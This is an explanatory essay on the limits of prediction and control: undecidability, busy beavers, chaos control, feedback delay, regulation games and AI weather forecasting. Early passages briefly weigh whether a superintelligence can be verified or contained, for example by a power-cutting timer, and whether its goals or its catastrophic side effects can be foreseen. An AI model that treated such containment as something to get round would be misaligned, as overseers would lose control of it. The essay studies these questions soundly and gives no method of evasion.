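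A problem can also be undecidable in general even though many of its cases can be solved. The busy beaver of a given size is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no single method can identify it for every size. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the best five-state program then known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 other five-state programs seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. Quanta Magazine reported in July 2024 that a team of programmers had settled the five-state case. The six-state case is far harder, since the best six-state program known in 2016 wrote more than 10^18,267 symbols.

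A program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check, though some researchers have used busy beavers, tiny programs that run for a very long time before stopping, to argue that a superintelligence must be harder still to check because it is so much larger. A payroll program with a million lines always stops if every loop in it has a fixed limit, while experts can spend decades trying to work out whether a five-state machine stops. Engineers can also contain a program they don't understand, for example with a timer that cuts the power after an hour.

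The same researchers acknowledge that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, works for tasks such as scheduling trains. They think it is useless for a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would need the state of the whole world as its input to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgement that the theorem does not establish. A harder obstacle may be that nobody has a formal definition of harm. Even a proof that two trains will never share a section of track depends on sensors that correctly report where the trains are.

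People can therefore avoid the worst case by choosing to build systems that they can check. But developers train today's large AI models on data instead of writing them line by line, and nobody has a general proof that such a model will do no harm.

### Processes without a shortcut

In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, a checker can identify every harmful program by simulating it until it reaches its harmful step, but it cannot always confirm that a harmless program is harmless. Even for harmful programs, a simulation that takes as long as the program itself gives no warning.

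The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to work through its steps. His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with one black cell in a row of white ones and produces a new row from each old one. A cell turns black if its left neighbour was black while it and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white while at least one of the other two was black. Although the rule is simple, the colours in the middle column follow no obvious pattern. Rule 30's irreducibility was still unproven in 2019, when Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut to the colour of a distant cell in that column.

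*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, also concedes that irreducibility in any given natural system is an expectation based on experience, because proving that no shortcut exists is extremely difficult. Its main evidence comes from chess, where people know every rule. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model on the judgements of a leading chess program and had it play without searching through future moves. The model reached a rating of about 2900 in fast online games but remained weaker than that program. The essay treats the shortfall as a sign that there is no complete shortcut. But 2900 is grandmaster strength, so training had also given the model a shortcut past most of the calculation.

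Irreducibility fixes the number of steps, but not how fast someone can carry them out. If a simulator runs *s* times as fast as the real process, it reaches an event due at time *t* after *t*/*s*, which leaves a warning of

*t*(1 − 1/*s*).

A simulator that runs ten times as fast as the process it models would give nine days' warning of an event due in ten days, while one that runs at the same speed would give none. Faster computers therefore help with slow processes, such as the spread of a disease, if the model is accurate. They help much less if the process is a computer program running on the fastest machines available. This gives some support to step 4, the claim that more intelligence may not provide enough time.

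Many questions about a process can be answered without computing every step. Even when there is no shortcut for predicting the details, there may be one for predicting an average, such as the pressure of a gas.

### Forecasters inside the world they forecast

A real forecaster is part of the world it predicts, unlike Laplace's intellect, which seems to look at the universe from outside. Being part of the world limits what a forecaster can predict, even if the world is neither chaotic nor hard to compute. Wolpert (2007) proved this in *Physical limits of inference* for any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers, whatever the laws of nature are.

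David Wolpert's reasoning resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. If Laplace's intellect is asked at noon whether its answer to that same question at one o'clock will be "no", it cannot answer correctly. "Yes" would be wrong because its answer was not "no", and "no" would be wrong because its answer was "no". *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) considers whether a second intellect could handle the questions the first cannot answer, with an overseer choosing between them. This fails because the two intellects and the overseer together count as a single predictor, and there is a question that this predictor cannot answer correctly either.

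For any one predictor, the theorem guarantees only that there is some question about itself that it cannot answer correctly. It does not show that anything important is unpredictable, and an outsider could answer that question easily. Wolpert's result about pairs of predictors is more relevant to catastrophes. Two independent predictors cannot each be sure of predicting the other. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If each could foresee the other's choice, both would win, which is impossible. Two rival powers with excellent forecasting machines could therefore still surprise each other, although either could assign odds to the other's actions.

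Ganguly (2025) claims in *Dual Computational Horizons* that an AI system cannot in general work out how far ahead it can predict reliably. His argument combines the exponential growth of errors in chaotic systems with the halting problem and Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If he is right, a superintelligence could not always know when to stop trusting its forecasts.

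Ganguly's argument is only a sketch, and it omits the most important step. He states that deciding whether a forecast stays accurate is related to the halting problem, but he does not show how to turn one problem into the other. His claim also concerns arbitrary environments, so even a complete proof would not rule out estimating the horizon in a particular one, as meteorologists do by comparing past forecasts with the weather that followed.

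Publishing a forecast creates a further complication, because people may react to it. Suppose a city will have 10,000 cases of a new disease if nobody takes precautions, and that every ten cases officials forecast lead people to prevent six. If officials publish a forecast of *F*, the actual number of cases is

*A* = 10,000 − 0.6*F*.

A forecast of 10,000 cases leads to only 4,000. If the officials had forecast 4,000 instead, people would have relaxed and 7,600 would have fallen ill. But a forecast of 6,250 leads to exactly 6,250 cases. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast and stays within fixed bounds. Finding that forecast requires knowing how people will react to it, and a more intelligent forecaster might predict those reactions better.

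Sudden reactions can make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose the city closes schools and workplaces only when the forecast is above 5,000 cases. Any forecast above 5,000 then leads to closures that hold cases to 1,000, and any other forecast leads to 10,000. No published forecast can be right, because each one leads to the opposite outcome. The halting checker cannot exist for the same reason.

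Yet a forecast of 10,000 cases would spare the city 9,000 of them. The forecast would be wrong because people acted on it, so self-defeating forecasts are weak evidence that people cannot prevent harm. Officials could avoid the error by stating the condition, "10,000 unless we close the schools". They would still have trouble proving afterwards that they had been right, and residents who think the last warning was a false alarm may ignore the next. McDonough's historical example is Marx, whose account of capitalism's faults could have shown capitalists what to fix to avoid a revolution. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it, because we cannot observe what would have happened without Marx's books.

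Some forecasts cause what they predict, so even an accurate warning can do harm. If depositors hear a warning that their bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

### Predicting a more capable mind

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once machines became more intelligent than people, our existing models of the world would no longer apply and prediction would fail. The reasoning is that anyone who could work out exactly what a much cleverer mind would do would have to be about as clever.

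Vinge did make some forecasts about greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he named human extinction as a possible result. Forecasting a date and a kind of event requires far less detail than forecasting what the machines would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Vinge's claim with an example from chess in a series of essays in 2008. A weak player facing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, cannot predict his moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as Kasparov. But the weak player can predict with great confidence that Kasparov will win.

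Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics.

Yudkowsky also showed that confidence in Kasparov's victory comes from knowing that he chooses moves because they lead to a win, not from knowing which moves he will make. Suppose the weak player writes down honest odds for Kasparov's move in each position, and someone builds a machine that picks its moves at random with those odds. The weak player is exactly as uncertain about the machine's next move as about Kasparov's, but would expect a much easier game against the machine.

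Outcomes are easier to predict than paths when something keeps steering towards the same end. If a chess opponent blocks one of Kasparov's attacks, he finds another, so the details of the first hardly affect who wins. Skilled pinball players also steer when they keep returning the ball to a scoring ramp. Without steering, or the kind of averaging that occurs in a gas, the end of a chaotic path is usually as unpredictable as the path itself.

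The prediction also requires knowing what the stronger side wants and whether the game leaves room for skill. Chess has a known goal and rewards skill, but noughts and crosses leaves no room for it. Nobody has shown which of these games the real world resembles more, and people may not know what an advanced AI system is trying to achieve. If two superintelligences were evenly matched and wanted opposite things, neither would be the favourite.

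Yudkowsky's reply works best when the catastrophe is the stronger mind's goal, or a step towards it. It helps much less with side effects, which are the pessimists' main concern. A spectator may be sure that Kasparov will win without knowing which pieces will be left on the board, because Kasparov will sacrifice or keep each one depending on how the game develops. Someone who cared about one pawn would learn little about its fate from Kasparov's rating, though the rating would still be a good reason not to stake the pawn on the game.

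## Control theory and game theory on preventing harm without predicting it

Von Neumann and Popper both rejected step 3 because they thought people could prevent harm without foreseeing it, by correcting the effects of change as they appeared. A household thermostat, for example, keeps a room near 20°C by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off, without forecasting the weather or who will leave a window open. Engineers call this control, which means acting on a system, usually in response to what it does, to keep it within chosen bounds.

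Controlling a room's temperature with a thermostat is easy because the room cools slowly and never gets colder than the air outside. The pessimists worry about systems in which small errors grow. Chaotic systems are a good test of whether control requires forecasting far ahead, since nobody can predict them for long.

### Holding a chaotic system on a chosen path

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to keep a chaotic system on a regular path with only tiny adjustments. A chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many repeating paths, but each path is unstable, so the system never stays on one for long. The controller picks one path, waits until the system comes near it, and then slightly changes an adjustable setting at each step to bring the system back on course.

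Lorenz's rule for numbers between 0 and 1 shows how this works. It repeatedly doubles a number, subtracting the result from 2 whenever it exceeds 1. The rule leaves two-thirds unchanged, since 2 − 2 × ⅔ = ⅔. But a number that starts 0.01 above two-thirds is 0.02 below it after one step and 0.04 above it after two, and it soon wanders over the whole range. Suppose a controller may add or subtract up to 0.02 at each step. When the number is 0.01 too high, the controller adds 0.02 to the next result, which makes it exactly two-thirds.

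The controller must first wait until the number comes within 0.01 of two-thirds. Since the numbers spread evenly over the range, this takes about 50 steps on average. Halving the largest nudge doubles the wait. Ott and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a system with two variables, where the wait grew somewhat faster than the nudges shrank.

Suppose the controller's instruments are accurate only to 0.003. Each correction will then miss by up to 0.006, which is close enough for the next nudge to fix, so the controller can hold the number near two-thirds forever. A forecast of the uncontrolled sequence made with the same instruments would fail after seven or eight steps. The controller succeeds because it looks only one step ahead and measures again before the error grows too large to correct. In a later article also titled *Controlling Chaos*, Ott and Spano (1995) call it a paradox that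 the sensitivity which prevents long-range prediction also allows control with tiny nudges.

Random disturbances are harder to deal with. When Ott and colleagues added noise to their simulation, an occasional large disturbance knocked the system off its path, and it moved chaotically until it came close enough to the path for the controller to bring it back. More noise made these chaotic bursts more frequent. If a single burst were catastrophic, regaining control afterward would not prevent the harm.

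The method works from a record of measurements, so a controller does not need the system's equations. By August 1990 experimenters had used it to control a real physical system without a model. But the record must be long enough to show how the system behaves near the chosen path, the system must keep behaving the same way, and someone must be able to adjust a setting. A society that wants to control a new technology may meet none of these conditions.

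### Steering simulated weather

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, applied the idea to Lorenz's 1963 model, whose path traces two loops like a butterfly's wings and switches between them irregularly. They used one simulation as the "real" weather, whose state the controller had to estimate from observations. The controller ran several forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any switched wings, it nudged the "real" system, choosing the nudge from the difference between the best and worst forecasts. According to *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), a post on the mathematics blog ThatsMaths, the controlled system stayed on the same wing at least 80% of the time.

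This test was fairer than most earlier ones because it hid the real system. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* that earlier researchers simulated a storm, altered it and compared the two versions over periods longer than anyone can forecast. This in effect gave the controller perfect foresight.

Later, *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) tested whether a controller with only partial and imperfect observations could avert extremes in a model where a ring of variables represents the weather around the globe. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (Sawada, 2024) used 40 variables and let the controller measure every second one. The controller acted only when a forecast about one day ahead showed a value in roughly the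 top 0.1%, and small, local, occasional nudges were enough to reduce the extremes.

Liu, Huang and Lall (2025) added seasons and random noise to another of Lorenz's models in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*. Their controller had two possible alarms. One went off when errors were about to grow unusually fast, and the other when the system was likely to enter a dangerous pattern. The two tended to go off together. But the controller could observe every variable, which nobody can do with the real atmosphere, and seasons change far more predictably than technology does.

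Sawada, Minamide and colleagues then tried to weaken a tropical cyclone in a realistic weather model. Every hour for three days, their controller ran 100 one-hour forecasts and removed water vapour from the lowest layer of air where, judging by the forecasts, this would weaken the storm most. In five of six settings, the pressure at the centre rose and the winds weakened substantially. The sixth, which confined the controller to the fewest places, failed. Successful interventions covered as little as 1,000 square kilometres at a time, whereas an earlier proposal to cool the sea surface would have needed to cover about 100,000.

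This controller had great advantages over anyone facing a real storm. It received hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km, and its forecasts came from the same model that produced the storm. Every hour it could choose a new place to remove about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air, which would mean cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%. Even so, it aimed only to raise the central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that real cyclones are controllable. In Project Stormfury, which began in 1962, American researchers dropped silver iodide into real hurricanes and never confirmed that it weakened them.

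The Japanese government has a research programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. Some researchers now look for useful nudges using AI weather models, which run much faster than conventional ones. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) is one attempt. But Palmer noted that AI weather models fail to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, so a nudge that works in one of them may not work in the atmosphere.

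### Acting on a warning sign

A controller can sometimes prevent extreme events even when nobody knows what triggers them. In *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow*, Farazmand and Sapsis (2019) simulated a fluid that occasionally loses energy in violent bursts. Just before a burst, energy drains from one large wave into a particular smaller one, but nobody knew why. Their controller monitored the large wave and damped the smaller one only when the large one weakened. The extreme bursts disappeared from the statistics, and the ordinary turbulence changed little.

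The warning sign was reliable, with a false-positive rate of 0.85% and a false-negative rate of 0.26%. But it gave little time to respond, and Farazmand and Sapsis expected that a laboratory version would need high-speed measurements. These bursts also involve the whole fluid. Controlling extreme events at a single point seemed infeasible, because a controller would have to locate and follow them.

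In *Data-driven prediction and prevention of extreme events*, Bialonski, Ansmann and Kantz (2015) gave their controller even less information. They simulated a chain of 100 linked units in which a burst of activity occasionally starts somewhere and spreads, rather like an epileptic seizure. The controller had no access to the equations and received only one of each unit's two variables. It made forecasts by finding the moments most similar to the present in a record that contained 13 earlier bursts.

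These forecasts predicted only 26% of bursts 30 time units ahead, which is less than half of one ordinary oscillation. But the controller made a new forecast every ten time units, so it had up to three chances to predict each burst, and the later forecasts were better. By nudging at most three units at a time, it prevented every burst in a run that would otherwise have had about 31.

Of the controller's 262 alarms, 74 were false, even though only 0.4% of its 20,401 checks produced a false alarm. When a harm is rare, nothing is wrong during almost every check, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. False alarms hardly matter in a simulation, but they would matter a great deal if each one shut down a power grid.

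Bialonski and colleagues also measured how much timing and place matter. For one burst, a nudge of 0.0001 near where it was about to start was enough to prevent it, while a nudge to a distant unit had to be a million times as large. Once the burst had started, even the best-placed nudges had to be far larger than before.

These simulations are good evidence that preventing an event doesn't require a long-range forecast of it. But both controllers relied on data from earlier extremes. If a society would not survive the first catastrophe of some kind, it can't learn the warning signs from 13 previous ones, though it may learn them from smaller accidents that begin the same way.

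### How delay limits control

The controllers that worked all acted before the harm had grown very much. A simple equation gives an idea of how fast is fast enough. Let *x* be the amount by which some harm exceeds a tolerable level, and suppose that without any correction it grows at a rate *a*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax*.

It then doubles every (ln 2)/*a*. Now suppose officials correct the harm in proportion to its size, with strength *k*, but only after a response delay. The delay is *τ* here, to avoid confusion with the d in d*x*/d*t*. The equation becomes

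d*x*/d*t* = *ax*(*t*) − *kx*(*t* − *τ*).

If *k* is smaller than *a*, the correction is too weak to stop the growth. If *k* is too large, the officials overcorrect, like someone in a shower with slow pipes who keeps turning the tap because the water hasn't changed yet, and the swings get bigger each time.

At the upper limit for *k*, the harm swings up and down forever without growing or shrinking. Putting a swing of frequency *ω* into the equation gives *a* = *k* cos *ωτ* and *ω* = *k* sin *ωτ*, and therefore tan *ωτ* = *ω*/*a*. Between zero and a right angle, the tangent of an angle is always larger than the angle itself, so *ω*/*a* must be larger than *ωτ*. This is possible only if

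*aτ* < 1.

The range of workable strengths narrows as the delay approaches this limit. When *aτ* is 0.5, *k* can be anywhere between *a* and about 2.5*a*. When *aτ* is 0.9, *k* must be between *a* and about 1.17*a*, and when *aτ* is 1, no value works. The delay must therefore be shorter than about 1.44 (1/ln 2) doubling times, which means the harm must grow less than about 2.7-fold before the correction arrives.

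If a harm doubles every seven months, the longest tolerable delay in responding is about 10 months. If it doubles every four months, the limit falls to about 5.8 months. An agency that takes six months to respond could therefore control the first harm but not the second. These numbers are only illustrative, because the doubling times are estimates for the length of task that AI models can complete, and nobody has shown that any harm grows at the same rate.

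In theory, officials can tolerate delays up to twice as long if they also respond to how fast the harm is growing. They can tolerate even longer delays by using a model to predict the harm. They take the last measurement, add the predicted growth since then, subtract the effect of corrections already on their way, and respond to the result. With a perfect model and perfect measurements, this would work for any delay.

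Prediction across the delay multiplies measurement errors by e^(*aτ*). With a delay of 12 months and a doubling time of four months, errors grow eightfold. Suppose officials count 100 cases of some harm, give or take 5. Without any correction, there would be 800 cases a year later, give or take 40. If corrections already under way will remove 750, the officials should expect 50 cases, give or take 40. The error is 5% of the uncorrected total but 80% of the cases they expect to remain. An error in the doubling time would be worse. Officials who thought it was seven months would expect the 100 cases to grow to about 330 without correction, instead of 800.

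Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with the same problem in chaotic systems that change at least as fast as anyone can measure and nudge them. They showed in simulations that calculating each nudge one or more cycles in advance could work. Delay therefore brings back some need for foresight, but the forecast only has to reach as far as the delay, which is a much weaker requirement than step 3 suggests. Delay is also a reason to take step 4 seriously, because if technology speeds up and institutions do not, technology will double more times during each delay.

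The equation overstates the danger of harms that stop growing by themselves, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect, and understates the danger of irreversible ones. It allows harm to overshoot for a while and then come back down, but there could be no recovery from an overshoot that killed everyone.

### Technologies with many users who learn

Unlike people trying to weaken a cyclone, regulators often face opponents who try to outwit them. In *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?* (2017), Dimitri Kusnezov of the US Department of Energy and Wendell Jones of Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that technologies such as hacking tools and gene editing may be very hard to regulate because they have too many users who learn too fast.

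Kusnezov and Jones use the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game can gain by changing strategy alone. They think a treaty lasts when negotiators have found such an equilibrium, because no country gains by breaking it. Nuclear treaties could work because there were few players, but Kusnezov and Jones doubt the same approach would work for technologies that almost anyone can buy.

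They used a model in which *p* players each have many strategies. Each player keeps a running score *Q* for every strategy and updates it after each round:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + payoff.

The payoff is what that strategy earns against the other players' current choices. The memory-loss rate *α* runs from 0, where players forget nothing, to 1, where only the latest round counts. Players then choose each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(*βQ*), where *β* measures how strongly they favour strategies that have worked before. If *β* is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they almost always choose the strategy with the highest score. When there are many players and strategies, their behaviour settles down only if, roughly,

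*α*/*β* > √*p*.

According to Kusnezov and Jones, it is chaotic below that boundary. Since *α* cannot be more than 1, a technology with 10,000 users would settle down only if *β* were below about 0.01. At that value, users are only about 1% more likely to choose a strategy than one that scores a point lower. Real hackers presumably remember what worked and do it again, which means a small *α* and a large *β*. Kusnezov and Jones conclude that regulators would have to push *β* almost to zero, either by making every option about equally unattractive or by persuading most users to follow ethical norms.

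The claim that such a game may have no Nash equilibrium is wrong. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and strategies has at least one, provided that players can choose at random with fixed odds. But the players may never reach it. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. If each player instead keeps responding to the other's recent habits, they may cycle through rock, paper and scissors without ever settling. A treaty could in principle specify an equilibrium that the players would not find themselves, although with thousands of players nobody may be able to calculate it.

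The boundary comes from *The Prevalence of Chaotic Dynamics in Games with Many Players*, by James Sanders, Doyne Farmer and Tobias Galla. They drew the payoffs at random and found that the stable region shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. Outside that region, play can be chaotic, but it can also follow a regular cycle or settle at one of several resting points.

Real payoffs are not random either. Millions of drivers learn quickly and strongly prefer what has worked before, yet they all settle on the same side of the road because each gains by doing what the others do. Kusnezov and Jones use a separate number, *Γ*, for how closely the players' interests agree. It runs from −1, where one player's gain is another's loss, to *p* − 1, where everyone receives the same payoff. They guess that *Γ* lies between −1 and 0 for hacking, but their condition for stability does not include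 it. They also do not measure *α* or *β* for any real group of users.

Even if users never stop changing their strategies, regulators may still be able to limit the harm they do. Burglars keep changing their methods, but locks, alarms and police patrols can still limit burglaries. Kusnezov and Jones hope that chaotic games have stable statistical features, and they suggest that small, well-placed feedback like that of Ott and colleagues might make these games less unstable, but they do not say what the feedback would be. Stable averages would also be of little use if a single user could cause the catastrophe, as might be possible with an engineered virus.

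### Rules that need little foresight

How much foresight people need depends on how easily they can change course. In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when changing course is hard and the distant future is very uncertain.

To see why, imagine a city that has to match the size of its water supply to a changing need. Each year it pays a cost equal to the square of any mismatch, plus *c* times the square of any change it makes. If the city cares equally about all future years, its best plan gives less weight to each successive year of the forecast. Each year counts for a fraction *μ* of the year before, where

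*μ* + 1/*μ* = 2 + 1/*c*.

When *c* is 2, *μ* is 0.5, so the ten-year forecast has about a thousandth of the weight of this year's forecast. When change costs ten times as much, *μ* is 0.8 and the ten-year forecast has about a ninth of the weight. The long-range forecast matters more when the city is less flexible. The example assumes that the city can recover from a bad year. If the harm were irreversible, an early warning could be worth far more.

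Some rules need no forecast of the particular event. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading after a sharp fall in prices, whatever caused it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for the best rule of this kind for research on a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, a developer learns about the dangers privately as the research proceeds, and what it has developed cannot be undone. Given the same information, the developer would always want to go at least as far as the regulator would. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or when, and wants the rule with the best worst-case result.

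The solution is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard quota on how far the research may go. The developer pays no extra tax for further research below the quota, so it remains free to respond to bad news. If the developer becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want to stop too. At the quota, the developer has to stop however good the news has been.

The quota is meant to prevent what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of causing a visible accident each year. After three years without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.4%. Suppose also that success is worth 1 to both the developer and society, but in a catastrophe society would lose 100 and the developer only 10. Continuing then benefits the developer on average if the risk is below about 9%, but benefits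 society only if it is below about 1%. At 1.4%, the developer is rationally optimistic and should continue for its own benefit, although society would be better off on average if it stopped.

A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research does not solve this problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, in the worst case, the developer stays just optimistic enough to keep paying the tax, and the regulator's losses have no limit. Under the best rule, regulators who learn about the technology themselves can raise or lower the quota as their own beliefs change, but not simply because the developer has become more confident.

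The regulator still needs some foresight to set the quota. It needs a rough initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be, and it has to limit something connected to the danger. A cap on the computing power used to train AI models would not prevent harm from small models. The quota also has to be low enough to stop the research before the catastrophe. The mathematical model includes only one developer, who obeys the quota. With several developers in rival countries, the regulator would face von Neumann's problem that a ban has to be worldwide.

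## Forecasting experiments on weather and other physical systems

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and they have recorded their accuracy for decades. Weather is therefore the best-measured test of whether a new kind of intelligence can extend the limit that chaos sets on prediction. Conventional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve the equations of motion for the air. Most AI weather models are neural networks that do not contain these equations. They are trained on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours or a day ahead from its state at a given moment. Each prediction then becomes the input for the next, for as many days as the forecaster wants.

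AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures up to about ten days ahead. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares temperature forecasts over land for 2022. Three days ahead, the errors of Google's WeatherNext 2 were 25% smaller than those of the usual benchmark, the physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. When the European forecasts were given a standard statistical correction, the advantage was only about 13%. If errors double every 2.4 days, as Lorenz estimated for very small errors, a 25% cut adds roughly one day of useful forecast, a helpful but small gain, as the formula for *h* would suggest.

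### Good starting states found in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, reported a far larger gain, with skilful forecasts lasting about twice as long as the two weeks that meteorologists usually assume. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to forecast the weather from 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. They started each forecast from the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at that moment and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated how slightly changing each number in the starting state would affect the error, and shifted all the numbers a little to reduce it. They repeated this hundreds of times, first fitting two days of weather and gradually extending the fit to 14.

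Ten days ahead, the mean squared error was 86% lower, so the typical error was about 63% lower. The squared error fell by at least 77% in every one of the 732 forecasts. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. These forecasts had detectable skill for 33 days and met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days.

Lorenz's doubling rule shows why a starting state that gives the right forecast can exist even when nobody could have found it in time. From 0.1, the rule gives 0.8 after nine steps. Suppose someone measures a real system as 0.1, but nine steps later it is at 0.7. A researcher who knows the outcome can work backwards and find that a start of about 0.1002 leads to 0.7. This search is easy because the rule is so sensitive to its starting state that some number very close to 0.1 leads to almost any outcome. But a forecaster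 with instruments accurate to three decimal places had no reason at the start to prefer 0.1002 to 0.1 or 0.0998.

Vonich and Hakim matched the weather every six hours, which is harder than matching only a final value. In their longest fits, the starting state held only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather it had to reproduce. Nobody could match an arbitrary sequence this way, so GraphCast must have captured a good deal of how weather develops.

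Still, the 33-day figure depends heavily on the fitting, since detectable skill ended only a day after the fitted period did. The 14-day fits kept some advantage until nearly day 30 without using any information about the last 16 days. On day 15, the forecasts from the longer fits were about as accurate as ordinary forecasts are on day five, so one would expect them to stay useful for several more days.

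A forecaster on the day could hardly have picked out the better starting states. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in measurements of the atmosphere. As Judd and Smith's result implies, the forecaster could not have told from the observations which state was the true one. Adjustments from previous days would not help much either, because they changed substantially within a day and a half and nobody can calculate them until the weather they depend on has happened. Vonich and Hakim found that adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%.

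Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same 732 starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, the squared error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. The 21% may understate how much the starting states had improved, because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the information in them. In an earlier study of one heatwave, the improvement had carried over almost fully, and they had inferred that faults in the model were not critical. They changed their view after testing the larger sample. They now present the result as proof that such starting states exist, and acknowledge that nobody can yet identify them in real time.

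### Accurate forecasts without the butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be unsuitable for finding the limit of atmospheric predictability, since AI weather models do not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed that coarse-grained training data explain both this failure and much of the models' accuracy. The data describe the atmosphere at intervals of hours and on a grid too wide to show individual clouds. A network trained on them can learn the average effect of clouds on a cyclone without tracking each cloud, the scale at which errors grow fastest.

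Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a version of the Lorenz 96 model in which eight slow variables stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small features such as clouds. They trained 12 networks of identical design, half to predict the future and half to predict the past. Some received only the slow variables and others received all the variables, in snapshots taken ten, five or one simulation steps apart.

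The networks with the coarsest data forecast the slow variables well, and small errors in their forecasts grew slowly, with a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true system's. The network with complete data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Choosing what to leave out can therefore produce a model in which errors grow more slowly than in the real atmosphere. This can improve forecasts of large features, but it can also mislead, because several forecasts from such a model may agree and still all be wrong.

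Networks that predicted the past gave further evidence that coarse data make a system look smoother than it is. Friction and mixing make it almost impossible to calculate past weather from present weather, and when a physics-based model runs in reverse, tiny errors grow very quickly. Yet a network trained on real weather data made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. In the Lorenz system, networks could no longer predict the past when they had complete data.

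Hassanzadeh and colleagues then used the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast the weather in steps of 24, six, three or one hours. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour version and 2.0 days with the one-hour version. In the one-hour version, small errors grew much more like they do in a physics-based model.

Part of that drop may come simply from the number of steps, since every step adds some error. The one-hour version must feed its forecast back into itself 48 times to reach two days, while the 24-hour version needs only about nine steps to reach nine days. The Lorenz experiment suggests that extra steps alone do not create butterfly-like growth, because networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with the shortest step. It does not show how much of the lost accuracy comes from each cause. Hassanzadeh and colleagues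 do not claim that the one-hour version shows the real butterfly effect, and at the smallest scales its forecasts came to differ from one another by more than is physically possible.

They conclude that coarse-graining helps a model predict large weather patterns some days ahead, but is a defect if the model is meant to represent the physics. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small errors may affect large patterns only weakly. If so, the missing butterfly effect matters less, and the atmosphere is more predictable than Lorenz feared. Running their adjusted starting states in a detailed physics-based model would be a useful test, which they leave to future research.

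Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 forecasts from each of four such models. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread from small features to large ones, as they should. But the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small differences well.

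The evidence for that second finding is thin. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the models began with differences already at their maximum, so rapid growth was impossible. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, began with small differences, and they did not grow. All the forecasts also began on the same day, 26 June 2021. Chen and colleagues found a clearer fault in how the three purely data-driven models moved energy between small and large features, though these models produce skilful forecasts.

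### Record-breaking weather

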